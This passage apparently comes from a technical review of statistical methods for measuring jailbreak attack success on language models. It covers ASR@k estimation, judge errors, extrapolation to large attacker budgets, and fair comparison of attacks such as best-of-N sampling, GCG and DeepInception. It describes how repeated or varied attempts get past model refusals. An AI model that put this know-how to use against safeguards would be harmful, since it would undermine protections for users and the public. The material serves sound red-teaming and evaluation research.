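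A single log of attempts may also not suit every k. A model's temperature setting controls how random its responses are. For one small coding model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If attackers can choose the temperature, a test at the best setting for single attempts will understate what a persistent attacker can do.

### What stopping early destroys

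Many testers stop working on a goal after the first success, because real attackers would stop there too and further responses cost money. They can still make a basic estimate of ASR@k from the log by taking the share of goals on which the first success came within k attempts. But the unbiased formula no longer applies, because the number of attempts, n, depends on the outcome and the number of successes, c, is at most 1.

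Stopping at the first success also makes the per-attempt rate hard to estimate. If the first success comes on the third attempt, the observed rate is one in three. For a goal with a true rate of 10%, the observed rate averages about 26%. Pooling attempts over goals instead underestimates the average rate, because difficult goals use up most of the attempts. If a tester tries one goal with a rate of 50% and another with a rate of 1%, stopping on each at the first success or after 100 attempts, they will make about 2 attempts at the easy goal and 63 at the hard one. The pooled rate will be about 2.5%, although the average of the two rates is 25.5%.

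Early stopping also ties the data to one judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdict ends the search, it determines which responses other judges can assess. If the judge wrongly flags the third response as a success, the evaluator can't find out whether the tenth would have been a real one. The evaluator can't measure the all-of-k rate either, because there are no attempts after the first success.

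Running all n attempts at every goal avoids these problems. If that takes too many attempts, the tester can stop after several successes instead of one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that evaluations became more reliable when testers collected several flagged responses per goal. If the tester always continues until the fifth success, and it comes on attempt T, then 4/(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p.

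### How much the estimate could be off

An ASR@k computed from a log depends on which goals the tester happened to include and how the attempts at each goal happened to turn out. The choice of goals often matters more, but it is easy to overlook because logs contain so many attempts.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 10% of the attempts succeed. If all 10,000 attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.6 percentage points. But if the attack always succeeds on ten goals and never on the other 90, repeated attempts at the same goal add no information, and the margin is about ±6 points.

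Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their margins with the Wilson interval, which, unlike the usual textbook formula, still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The interval is a good choice for independent trials, but they count 1,000 prompts with five runs each as 5,000 trials. If the five runs of each prompt always agreed, there would be only 1,000 independent trials, and the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide.

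A safer method is to resample whole goals. The evaluator draws goals at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping each goal's complete log, until there are as many as in the original set. The evaluator then recomputes ASR@k, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. The logs already include the random variation between individual attempts, so the evaluator does not need to add it separately.

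Resampling the goals and then also redrawing each goal's number of successes from its observed rate can bias confidence intervals downward, because a goal with one success can lose it in the redraw but a goal with none can never gain one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Depth, Not Breadth*, which tested attacks on open-weight models with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, and the intervals came out too low. In a simulation with a per-attempt rate of 1% and a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, the interval contained the true value in only 4% of datasets.

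Redrawing from c/n has the same bias as the shortcut because it amounts to inserting the observed rate. The resampled results in that simulation would centre on about 47%. Zhang and colleagues report this problem and use only the lower end of the interval, which never exceeded the true value in the simulation. That is reasonable for showing that an attack works, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs the upper end, which is unreliable.

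Resampling goals estimates how the attack would do on other goals of the same kind. If the claim concerns only the listed goals, the relevant uncertainty is how much a second run would differ. When Zhang and colleagues reran four of their tests, the per-attempt rates moved by at most 0.32 percentage points. ASR@100 was almost as stable on three of the models, but on the fourth it fell from 15% to 8%. The attack on that model had succeeded only about 22 times in 10,000 attempts, and whether those successes fell on 8 goals or 15 was largely chance. ASR@k with a large k is therefore least precise for the strongest defences, where developers most want to quote it.

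### When nothing succeeds

If all 200 attempts at a goal fail, the formula gives an ASR@k of zero for every k up to 200. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample of a log without successes also gives zero. But the per-attempt rate need not be zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which 200 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

This gives p = 1.5%. A handy approximation for n failures and no successes is 3/n. (Zhang and colleagues give a limit of 3.6% for 0 broken goals out of 100, not 3%, because they use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

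If a test of 200 attempts produces no successes, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts could still have almost any chance of succeeding. At a success rate per attempt of p = 1.5%, that attacker is practically certain to succeed. Even at p = 0.1%, the chance is 63%, and a 200-attempt test of a goal with that rate would produce no successes 82% of the time.

By the same calculation, an evaluator needs about 4,300 attempts without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is at most 50%. To conclude with the same confidence that the chance is at most 5%, the evaluator needs about 58,000. These figures apply only to an attacker who keeps making the same kind of attempt as the evaluator.

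Testing many goals gives limited assurance, even when every attempt fails. If all 200 attempts at each of 50 goals fail, the average success rate over those goals is at most about 0.03%, but the rate for any one of them could still be 1.5%. The evidence is much weaker for untested goals. The attack could nearly always succeed on up to about 6% of similar goals, because a sample of 50 would miss all of those goals 5% of the time. The evaluator should report these upper bounds along with the zero observed successes.

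### Attempts that really differ

The formula gives the share of all possible selections of k attempts from the log that contain at least one success. This share estimates an attacker's chance of success within k attempts only if the logged attempts resemble those an attacker would make. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the attempts in their log did not resemble an attacker's.

One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks sent the same text every time, and they had switched off the randomness in the target model's responses. The 100 stored responses to each goal were therefore one attempt repeated, with tiny differences caused by how the hardware batches requests. Each response was genuine and looked normal. The per-attempt rates were still valid, but ASR@100 was measuring hardware noise. An audit of 95 stored tests found the defect in 6 of the 18 tests in that round and in parts of three earlier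 rounds. Zhang and colleagues turned the randomness on for all the attacks and reran the whole set.

As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median over goals. After the repair, this share was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. They treat a low share as a warning rather than an error, because a defence that works by blocking every attempt with the same standard refusal also produces identical responses.

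A high share isn't proof either, since a model can word the same refusal in many ways. The evaluator should also record how many distinct inputs the attack sent and which randomness settings the model used. The settings should match the live service, because testing with randomness off understates the risk from a service that keeps it on. When Zhang and colleagues switched off randomness in four undefended models, the number of goals broken within 100 attempts fell by 12 to 23 out of 100.

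Randomly selecting attempts also doesn't work for an attacker who learns. The fortieth attempt in a learner's log may depend on the previous 39, so a selection that includes it without them doesn't represent any real attacker. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget. An evaluator can apply this by running several separate campaigns of k attempts at each goal and measuring the share that succeed. Each campaign should use a different person, or software that starts afresh, because a person would remember earlier campaigns.

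### How the judge's errors grow with k

Everything so far has assumed that the labels in the log are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when they aren't. Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Then on average

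observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, while on the second it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare two systems.

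Under ASR@k, even rare false positives add up. If a judge mislabels 0.5% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. Missed successes matter less when the attack works often. If 5% of attempts succeed and the judge misses half of those successes, it will still detect at least one success in 100 attempts about 92% of the time.

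Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, at a default temperature, and scored the responses with three judges. The attack success rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under the stricter AI judge. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Even the 50% could in principle be all errors, since a false positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce it. Reading the responses by hand gave 42%, which suggests that most of the successes were real. But that was one person's informal judgement, and nobody had measured the AI judge's accuracy on this task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can comply after refusing once than of how often it does.

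Zhang and colleagues had two judges label the same 310,000 responses, and the judges agreed on 87.6% of them. In the worst case, one judge found successes on 41 of 100 goals and the other on 99. The second judge often flagged responses for harmful wording that they had merely repeated from the request.

It is hard to show beforehand that a judge is accurate enough for a large k. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 0.05%. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would require the judge to classify roughly 6,000 hand-labelled harmless responses without an error. Zhang and colleagues checked their main judge against 100 hand-labelled responses, none of them from an attack that used repeated attempts.

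### Correcting for the judge

Reading the flagged responses is the most dependable correction, and for a well-defended system it takes little work. In a test with 10,000 attempts, a false positive rate of 0.5% produces about 50 false flags. The evaluator can read every flagged response, correct c for each goal, and reapply the unbiased formula. The evaluator can also read a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

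If there are too many flagged responses to read, the evaluator can estimate the judge's precision, which is the share of them that are real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the attack success rate by this share. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

That correction underestimates success on goals with several flagged responses, because one harmful response is enough. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful. With a precision of 70% and independent errors, this chance is 70% for a goal with one flagged response and 97% for a goal with three. Repeated sampling remained highly effective after this second correction, and false positives often affected its results less than those of single attempts,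 because most of the successful runs had several harmful responses. The corrected figures are still too low if the judge missed any successes.

Per-attempt rates allow a correction for both kinds of error. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians have used since 1978, solves the formula above for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured success rate for the judge's errors, using true and false positive rates estimated from a hand-labelled sample. If the judge flags 12% of responses overall, and it flags 90% of successes and 5% of failures, the corrected rate is (12 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 8.2%.

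The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator, TPR minus FPR, is small. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, each percentage point of error in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by five points. The corrected rate is negative if the observed rate is below the estimated FPR, which will happen fairly often with strong defences. The correction is also for single-attempt rates, so an evaluator can't simply apply it to ASR@100 using error rates measured on single responses.

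A newer method, PPI++, uses hand labels on a sample of responses from the model under test. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's success rate over all responses, adds the hand-labelled rate in the sample, and subtracts the judge's rate in the same sample. If the judge flags 12% of all responses and 11% of the sample, but only 7% of the sample are real successes, the corrected rate is 12% + 7% − 11% = 8%. The labels can't be reused for another model, whereas error rates for Rogan–Gladen can, but only if the judge makes errors equally often on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this is generally true, citing earlier work in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

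The margin of error should include uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, does this with 10,000 rounds of resampling. Each round resamples the papers, draws new values for the judge's two error rates from the range that the hand-labelled sample allows, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. Evaluators can use the same procedure with goals in place of papers.

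No formula can correct for responses that the judge never assessed. The evaluation software that Zhang and colleagues used counts a failed call to the judge as "safe", so an expired quota or a brief outage lowers the measured attack success rate without an error message. They accept a result only if the judge assessed the expected number of responses, all its verdicts were readable, and the run finished normally.

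## Extrapolating to attackers with larger budgets

The unbiased estimator requires at least k attempts at every goal, so measuring ASR@10,000 on 159 goals would take 1.59 million attempts, more than many evaluators can make. They can instead make perhaps 100 attempts at each goal, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger budget. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which researchers disagree about.

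### The best-of-N study

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* made forecasts of this kind for models from 2024. It used 159 harmful requests and up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each, and people checked every response that the AI judge flagged. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack achieved 41% of the goals with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. (Asking once, without any variation, achieved 0.6%.)

The success rates roughly followed the formula

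−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same amount. On a graph with logarithmic scales it is a straight line, so it is easy to extend. A line through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has b = 0.28, and it implies a success rate of about 62% with 1,000 attempts and 88% with 100,000.

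To test the method, the researchers fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate at the end of the run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were good for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones, which made those models look safer than they were.

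Some curves also levelled off because of the stopping rule rather than the models. The search on each goal normally stopped when the judge flagged a response. If a person later rejected that response, the goal counted as a failure, even though the attacker still had attempts left. Extending such a curve would give a forecast that was too low.

When the researchers sent inputs that had worked once again, the inputs produced another harmful response about 20% of the time, according to the paper's introduction. The detailed results give 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. By either account, many of the successes depended on luck. The forecasting methods below assume roughly the same thing, since they treat attempts at a goal as independent draws with a fixed chance of success.

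### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is puzzling at first because, for a single goal, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* confirmed this for individual goals in the best-of-N data, although the average over goals follows a power law for most of the models.

This happens because goals differ in difficulty. If their per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every goal had the average rate of 50%, only 0.2% would be unbroken after 9 attempts. Attackers achieve the easy goals in the first few attempts, and the goals left after k attempts mostly have rates below about 1/k. The curve at large k therefore depends almost entirely on how many very hard goals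 there are.

The paper makes this exact. Let f(p) be the density of per-attempt rates over goals, so that a high f(p) means many goals have rates near p. If there are positive constants C and b such that

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) as p approaches zero

then for large k

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number once b is known. In words, the share of goals with rates below p must itself shrink as a power of p. With b = 0.3, for example, half as many goals have rates below 0.01% as have rates below 0.1%, and ten times as many attempts halves the number of unbroken goals. The reverse also holds under mild conditions, so a true power law in the average implies this pattern of very hard goals.

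*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a short version of the proof. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and averaging that over the density C × p^(b−1) gives the power law. The paper also covers the case where very hard goals are extremely rare, in which the unbroken share falls faster than any power law. The best-of-N study found one such exception, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The attack broke every goal on that model within the budget, so the model had no group of very hard goals to slow the decline.

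The theorem assumes that every goal has some chance of success. If a fifth of the goals were impossible, ASR@k could never exceed 80%, but a fitted power law would still climb towards 100%. This assumption is hard to check because a test of 100 attempts per goal can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

### Forecasting with SABER

Feng and colleagues turned this theory into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and fits a Beta distribution to the goals' success rates. Beta distributions are a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and the evaluator chooses the values that make the observed counts most likely. Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to b in the theorem, and a smaller α means more very hard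 goals. The method treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as probably hard, without setting its success rate to zero.

With a Beta distribution, the unbroken share after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The measured ASR@n supplies the constant, which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose a test finds an ASR of 60% at 100 attempts, and the fit gives α = 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, so it falls from 40% to 20%. The forecast ASR for 1,000 attempts is therefore 80%. If the evaluator had assumed all goals were alike, the unbroken share would have been 0.4^10 and the forecast 99.99%.

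Feng and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the formula. If those limits are 0.2 and 0.4, the forecast in this example runs from 75% to 84%. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the 60%, which has a margin of error of about ±8 points because it comes from a sample of 159 goals from a larger population.

The formula can also run backwards, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate τ:

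N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the same example, reaching 95% takes about 102,000 attempts. With α = 0.4 it takes about 18,000, and with α = 0.2 about 3.3 million. A forecast of attempts is therefore much more sensitive to α than a forecast of the success rate. (One sentence in the paper states that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but the formula implies the opposite.)

The main test used 100 attempts at each of 159 goals to forecast results at 1,000 attempts. Across the 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The abstract and results table both give these figures, but the introduction gives 1.25 for SABER.

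The baseline was biased because it inserted each goal's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a forecast of zero for any budget, so the baseline was bound to do badly on hard goals. The test was also fairly easy because the true rate was above 90% in eight of the 12 combinations, which left little room for a forecast to be many points too low. In one of these, SABER predicted that 3.6% of the goals would be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and 1.3% were. The error was only 2.3 points, but the forecast was almost three times the true share of unbroken goals, which matter most at larger budgets.

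SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the combinations and too high in two. The best-of-N study's forecasts also tended to be too low. If the true curve were a power law, a good method should miss about equally often in both directions, so this imbalance hints that the unbroken share shrinks faster than a power law would.

Feng and colleagues found that the better attack can change with the budget. With a single attempt, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a higher success rate than a second attack, but the second had overtaken it by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the first achieved 75% of the goals and the second 93%. An evaluator who tested each attack once and extrapolated only the more successful one would have chosen the attack that was weaker at larger budgets.

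### Getting more from a small sample

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why drawing a straight line through measured success rates is risky. The rates at different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are linked, and some rates are much noisier than others. Ordinary regression ignores both problems. More seriously, the early part of a curve may describe only the easier goals.

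A hypothetical example shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success on 90 goals and a 0.01% chance on another ten. On average, 64 goals are unbroken after 10 attempts and 10 after 100. A power law through those two points predicts 2 unbroken goals after 1,000 attempts, but the expected number is 9. The prediction is too low because almost all the early successes were on the easy goals, and hardly any of those were left after 100 attempts.

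*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* sorts the goals' observed rates into bins before fitting a distribution. Kazdan and colleagues also show that this method exaggerates the number of very hard goals, so its forecasts at large k are too low. They instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, as SABER does.

They combine this with a more efficient way to allocate attempts across goals. If half the attempts at a goal already succeed, more attempts at it barely improve a forecast for k = 1,000, so their rule always gives the next attempt to the goal with the fewest successes so far. It breaks ties in favour of the goal with the fewest attempts.

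They tested the combination on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each. Its forecasts were the closest to the true rates across models and datasets. They couldn't isolate how much the rule for allocating attempts contributed on the real data, though it helped considerably on artificial data with a few very hard goals.

Kazdan and colleagues' comparison is somewhat unfair to the best-of-N study. They report that straight-line regression sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, but the formula in the best-of-N study can't do that because it applies the power law to −log(ASR). The regression they describe applies the power law to the success rate itself, which gives a different and worse curve.

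### Three shapes for the curve

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a power law describes repeated sampling of plain harmful requests but can fail under a strong attack. They fitted Llama and OLMo models, with another language model as the judge, and proposed

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

When μ = 0, this is a power law with exponent ν. When μ is positive, the exponential term eventually dominates and the unbroken share drops rapidly toward zero. The researchers explain that a strong attack gives even the hardest goal a minimum chance of success, which is roughly μ when μ is small. The curve clearly departed from a power law for a small Llama model under attack, but stayed close to a power law for the stronger OpenAI model they tested.

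*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed exponent. In its model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across goals, so very hard goals become rare faster than any power of p, and the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

Biroli attributes the exponential collapse to the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once an attacker has made enough attempts to break the others, the whole curve depends on that request. The chance that every attempt on it fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, so the average does too. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the collapse came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits Halder and colleagues'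 contrast between strong and weak attacks, because a strong attack needs fewer attempts to break all but the hardest request. If Biroli is right, the collapse is a reasonable forecast for the requests in the test set but not for all the similar requests attackers might make.

Biroli fitted the drifting exponent to up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. On two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, the forecast of the share of requests left unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

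This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a forecast needs only a few responses. The fit used 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per request, three times the number of attempts it was predicting. All five models tested were open-weight, with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks also altered the model's internal representation of the input, which users of a hosted service can't do.

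The judge affected the results even more than the formula did. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the flags from Biroli's main judge, compared with 79% of those from a stricter judge. For the smaller Qwen model, the collapse began at about 100 attempts with the main judge and, based on the fitted curve, would begin at about 20,000 with the stricter one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, every goal appears to have a success rate of at least 1% per attempt, and any of these methods will forecast a success rate near 100% for a large budget.

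The table below shows how much the extrapolation depends on the choice of curve. The measured ASR@100 is 60% in every row, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent 0.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Exponent of 0.3 at 100 attempts, rising by 0.3 with each tenfold increase | 86% | 97.5% |
| Power law with exponent 0.3 and an exponential term, with the hardest goal at 0.1% per attempt | 92% | Over 99.9% |
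| All goals alike | 99.99% | 100% |
| Any of these curves, if a fifth of the goals are impossible | At most 80% | At most 80% |

The plain power law gives the lowest forecast of the first four, so it is the least cautious choice for a developer arguing that a model is safe. The evidence so far favours a curve that bends, at least for small open models. But impossible goals would lower the true rate, and under the stricter labels up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded.

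An evaluator can check the choice of curve against the test's own log before relying on it. With 100 attempts at each goal, the evaluator can fit the curve to the first 10, predict ASR@100 and compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the prediction is too low, the exponent is probably rising, and a forecast for 1,000 attempts is likely to be too low as well. This check covers only a tenfold increase in attempts. Forecasting a million attempts from the same log would mean extrapolating over a 10,000-fold increase, and none of these studies tested a forecast over a range that large.

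### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

A provider may instead want to know how bad the worst of a billion queries will be when each user sends something different. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment become less informative as the behaviour becomes rarer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast such behaviour from a test in which it never appears.

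One method estimates p, the chance that the model's response shows the forbidden behaviour, for each test query. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. The points usually lie close to a straight line, which the method extends to rarer queries.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. It is therefore about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 (a chance of about 0.2%) and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1.7%). A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing.

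Jones and colleagues used models from 2024 and queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In most of these experiments, p was the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but lower than the chance of any useful answer. A smaller experiment that sampled real responses also gave accurate forecasts.

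The total risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful response. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

Estimating such small values of p by brute force takes thousands of responses per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to cut this number by a factor of 10 to 20. They modify the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, then count each one for less to compensate. A response that is 1,000 times as likely from the modified model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a response. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it but outsiders testing a hosted model can't.

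A brute-force test shows why small probabilities of compliance matter. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters received 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. It complied with 1.6% of them when asked once at the most predictable sampling setting. When it generated 10,000 responses to each request at an ordinary setting, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

The forecast of the worst query can be far too low on real traffic. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

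They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test set contains the kinds of query that turn out worst. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably miss the dangerous ones, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. If those prompts have little in common with the rest, no calculation on the test set can reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

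### When the forecast no longer applies

All these methods assume that the attacker keeps using the same attack. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, Biroli excludes attacks that refine their inputs step by step, and Jones and colleagues assume attackers who don't adapt. In the best-of-N study, reaching a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 6,000 attempts with random variation alone, but only 274 when the researchers combined it with another technique. Even a perfect forecast for the original attack would have overstated the number of attempts needed by an attacker who combined the two by a factor of about 22.

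The fit also becomes invalid if the attacker's goals change. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe a particular set of requests under a particular attack and judge. When they fitted their method to 40 of the 159 requests and forecast the result for the full set, their average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points, but those requests all came from one benchmark. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

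Updating the safeguards changes the per-attempt success rates. Suppose an update makes every attempt a tenth as likely to succeed. In the example with 60% at 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts falls from 80% to 60%, and it takes 10,000 attempts to reach 80%. An update that makes some goals impossible would instead cap the success rate no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. The evaluator can't tell from the old log which of these has happened, so they have to repeat the small test on the updated system and fit the curve again.

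## Comparing results obtained under different budgets

Readers of evaluations often want to know which of two attacks is stronger or which of two models is safer. But the published figures usually come from different numbers of attempts, and that difference alone can determine which figure is higher.

### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) made the mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing two-year and three-year survival. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack achieved 89% of its goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from that year, while GCG, an established rival, achieved 31%. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

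Their attack collected 8 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether that response was a success. GCG spent 500 steps refining its input for each request, but then got only one response, under one fixed setting. The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1. (The scoring model could have passed over a response that the judge would have accepted, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this made only a modest difference.)

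An attack with a 1% chance of success per response on every goal would score 98% under the first rule and 1% under the second, so the two attacks' scores can't show which is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would give GCG credit for any success among 392 of the 500 inputs it built along the way. That would equalise the number of responses but not the computation, because GCG also uses computation to refine each input.

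Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. But when Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per setting from the 13B model, higher temperatures raised the best-of-49 rate while the one-shot rate mostly stayed near 20%. They conclude that most of the apparent vulnerability came from combining random settings with a rule that counts any success among many responses. The one-shot rate rose more on the smaller 7B model, so the settings probably had some effect of their own there.

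### Plain repetition as a baseline

The same problem affects comparisons between an attack and no attack. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attacks on eight models and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. Their baseline sent the unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31% and the best attack scored 88%, so the attack seemed to add 57 percentage points.

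Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, unmodified, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Repeating the requests therefore did better than most of the other attacks, which had published success rates below 60% on this model.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap between them means little. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and it can produce incoherent responses that some judges mistake for compliance. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and the model dates from 2023. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how easily current models comply. It does show that if the attack gets 50 attempts and the baseline gets one, the difference between their results combines the effect of the attack with the effect of 49 extra attempts.

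One response per request is also an unstable baseline. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five different random seeds and found that, at a temperature of 1.0, responses to 12% to 24% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, responses to 5% to 12% of prompts still switched, although some of those switches came from inconsistency in the judge rather than the model.

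However, plain repetition doesn't always match a real attack. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* compared 500 randomly varied attempts with 500 unmodified ones on models from 2024. The varied attempts achieved 24% of goals on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the unmodified ones achieved roughly 7%, 3% and 19%. A single unmodified request achieved 0.6% on Claude, so repetition accounts for about 19 points of the gain there and random variation for about 49.

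With the models' randomness turned off, repeating the plain request gained almost nothing. The baseline therefore has to use the same sampling settings and number of attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this matched baseline alongside the single-attempt one, with a record of which goals each achieved. Suppose an attack achieves 60 goals out of 100 and plain repetition achieves 50. The attack adds ten goals to what an attacker could already get if all 50 are among the 60, but it adds 40 if the two have only 20 goals in common.

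### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, DeepInception and Rewriting, on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They used 50 requests and an AI judge, then repeated the comparison with a different limit on the number of responses each attack could collect.

| Attack | Original responses per goal | Original success rate | Revised responses per goal | Revised success rate |
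|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 | 32% | 5 | 66% |
| Rewriting | Up to 25, in five separate searches | 64% | Up to 5, in one search | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original rules and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and don't claim statistical significance. But with 50 goals, the margin of error on each difference is about 17 to 19 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

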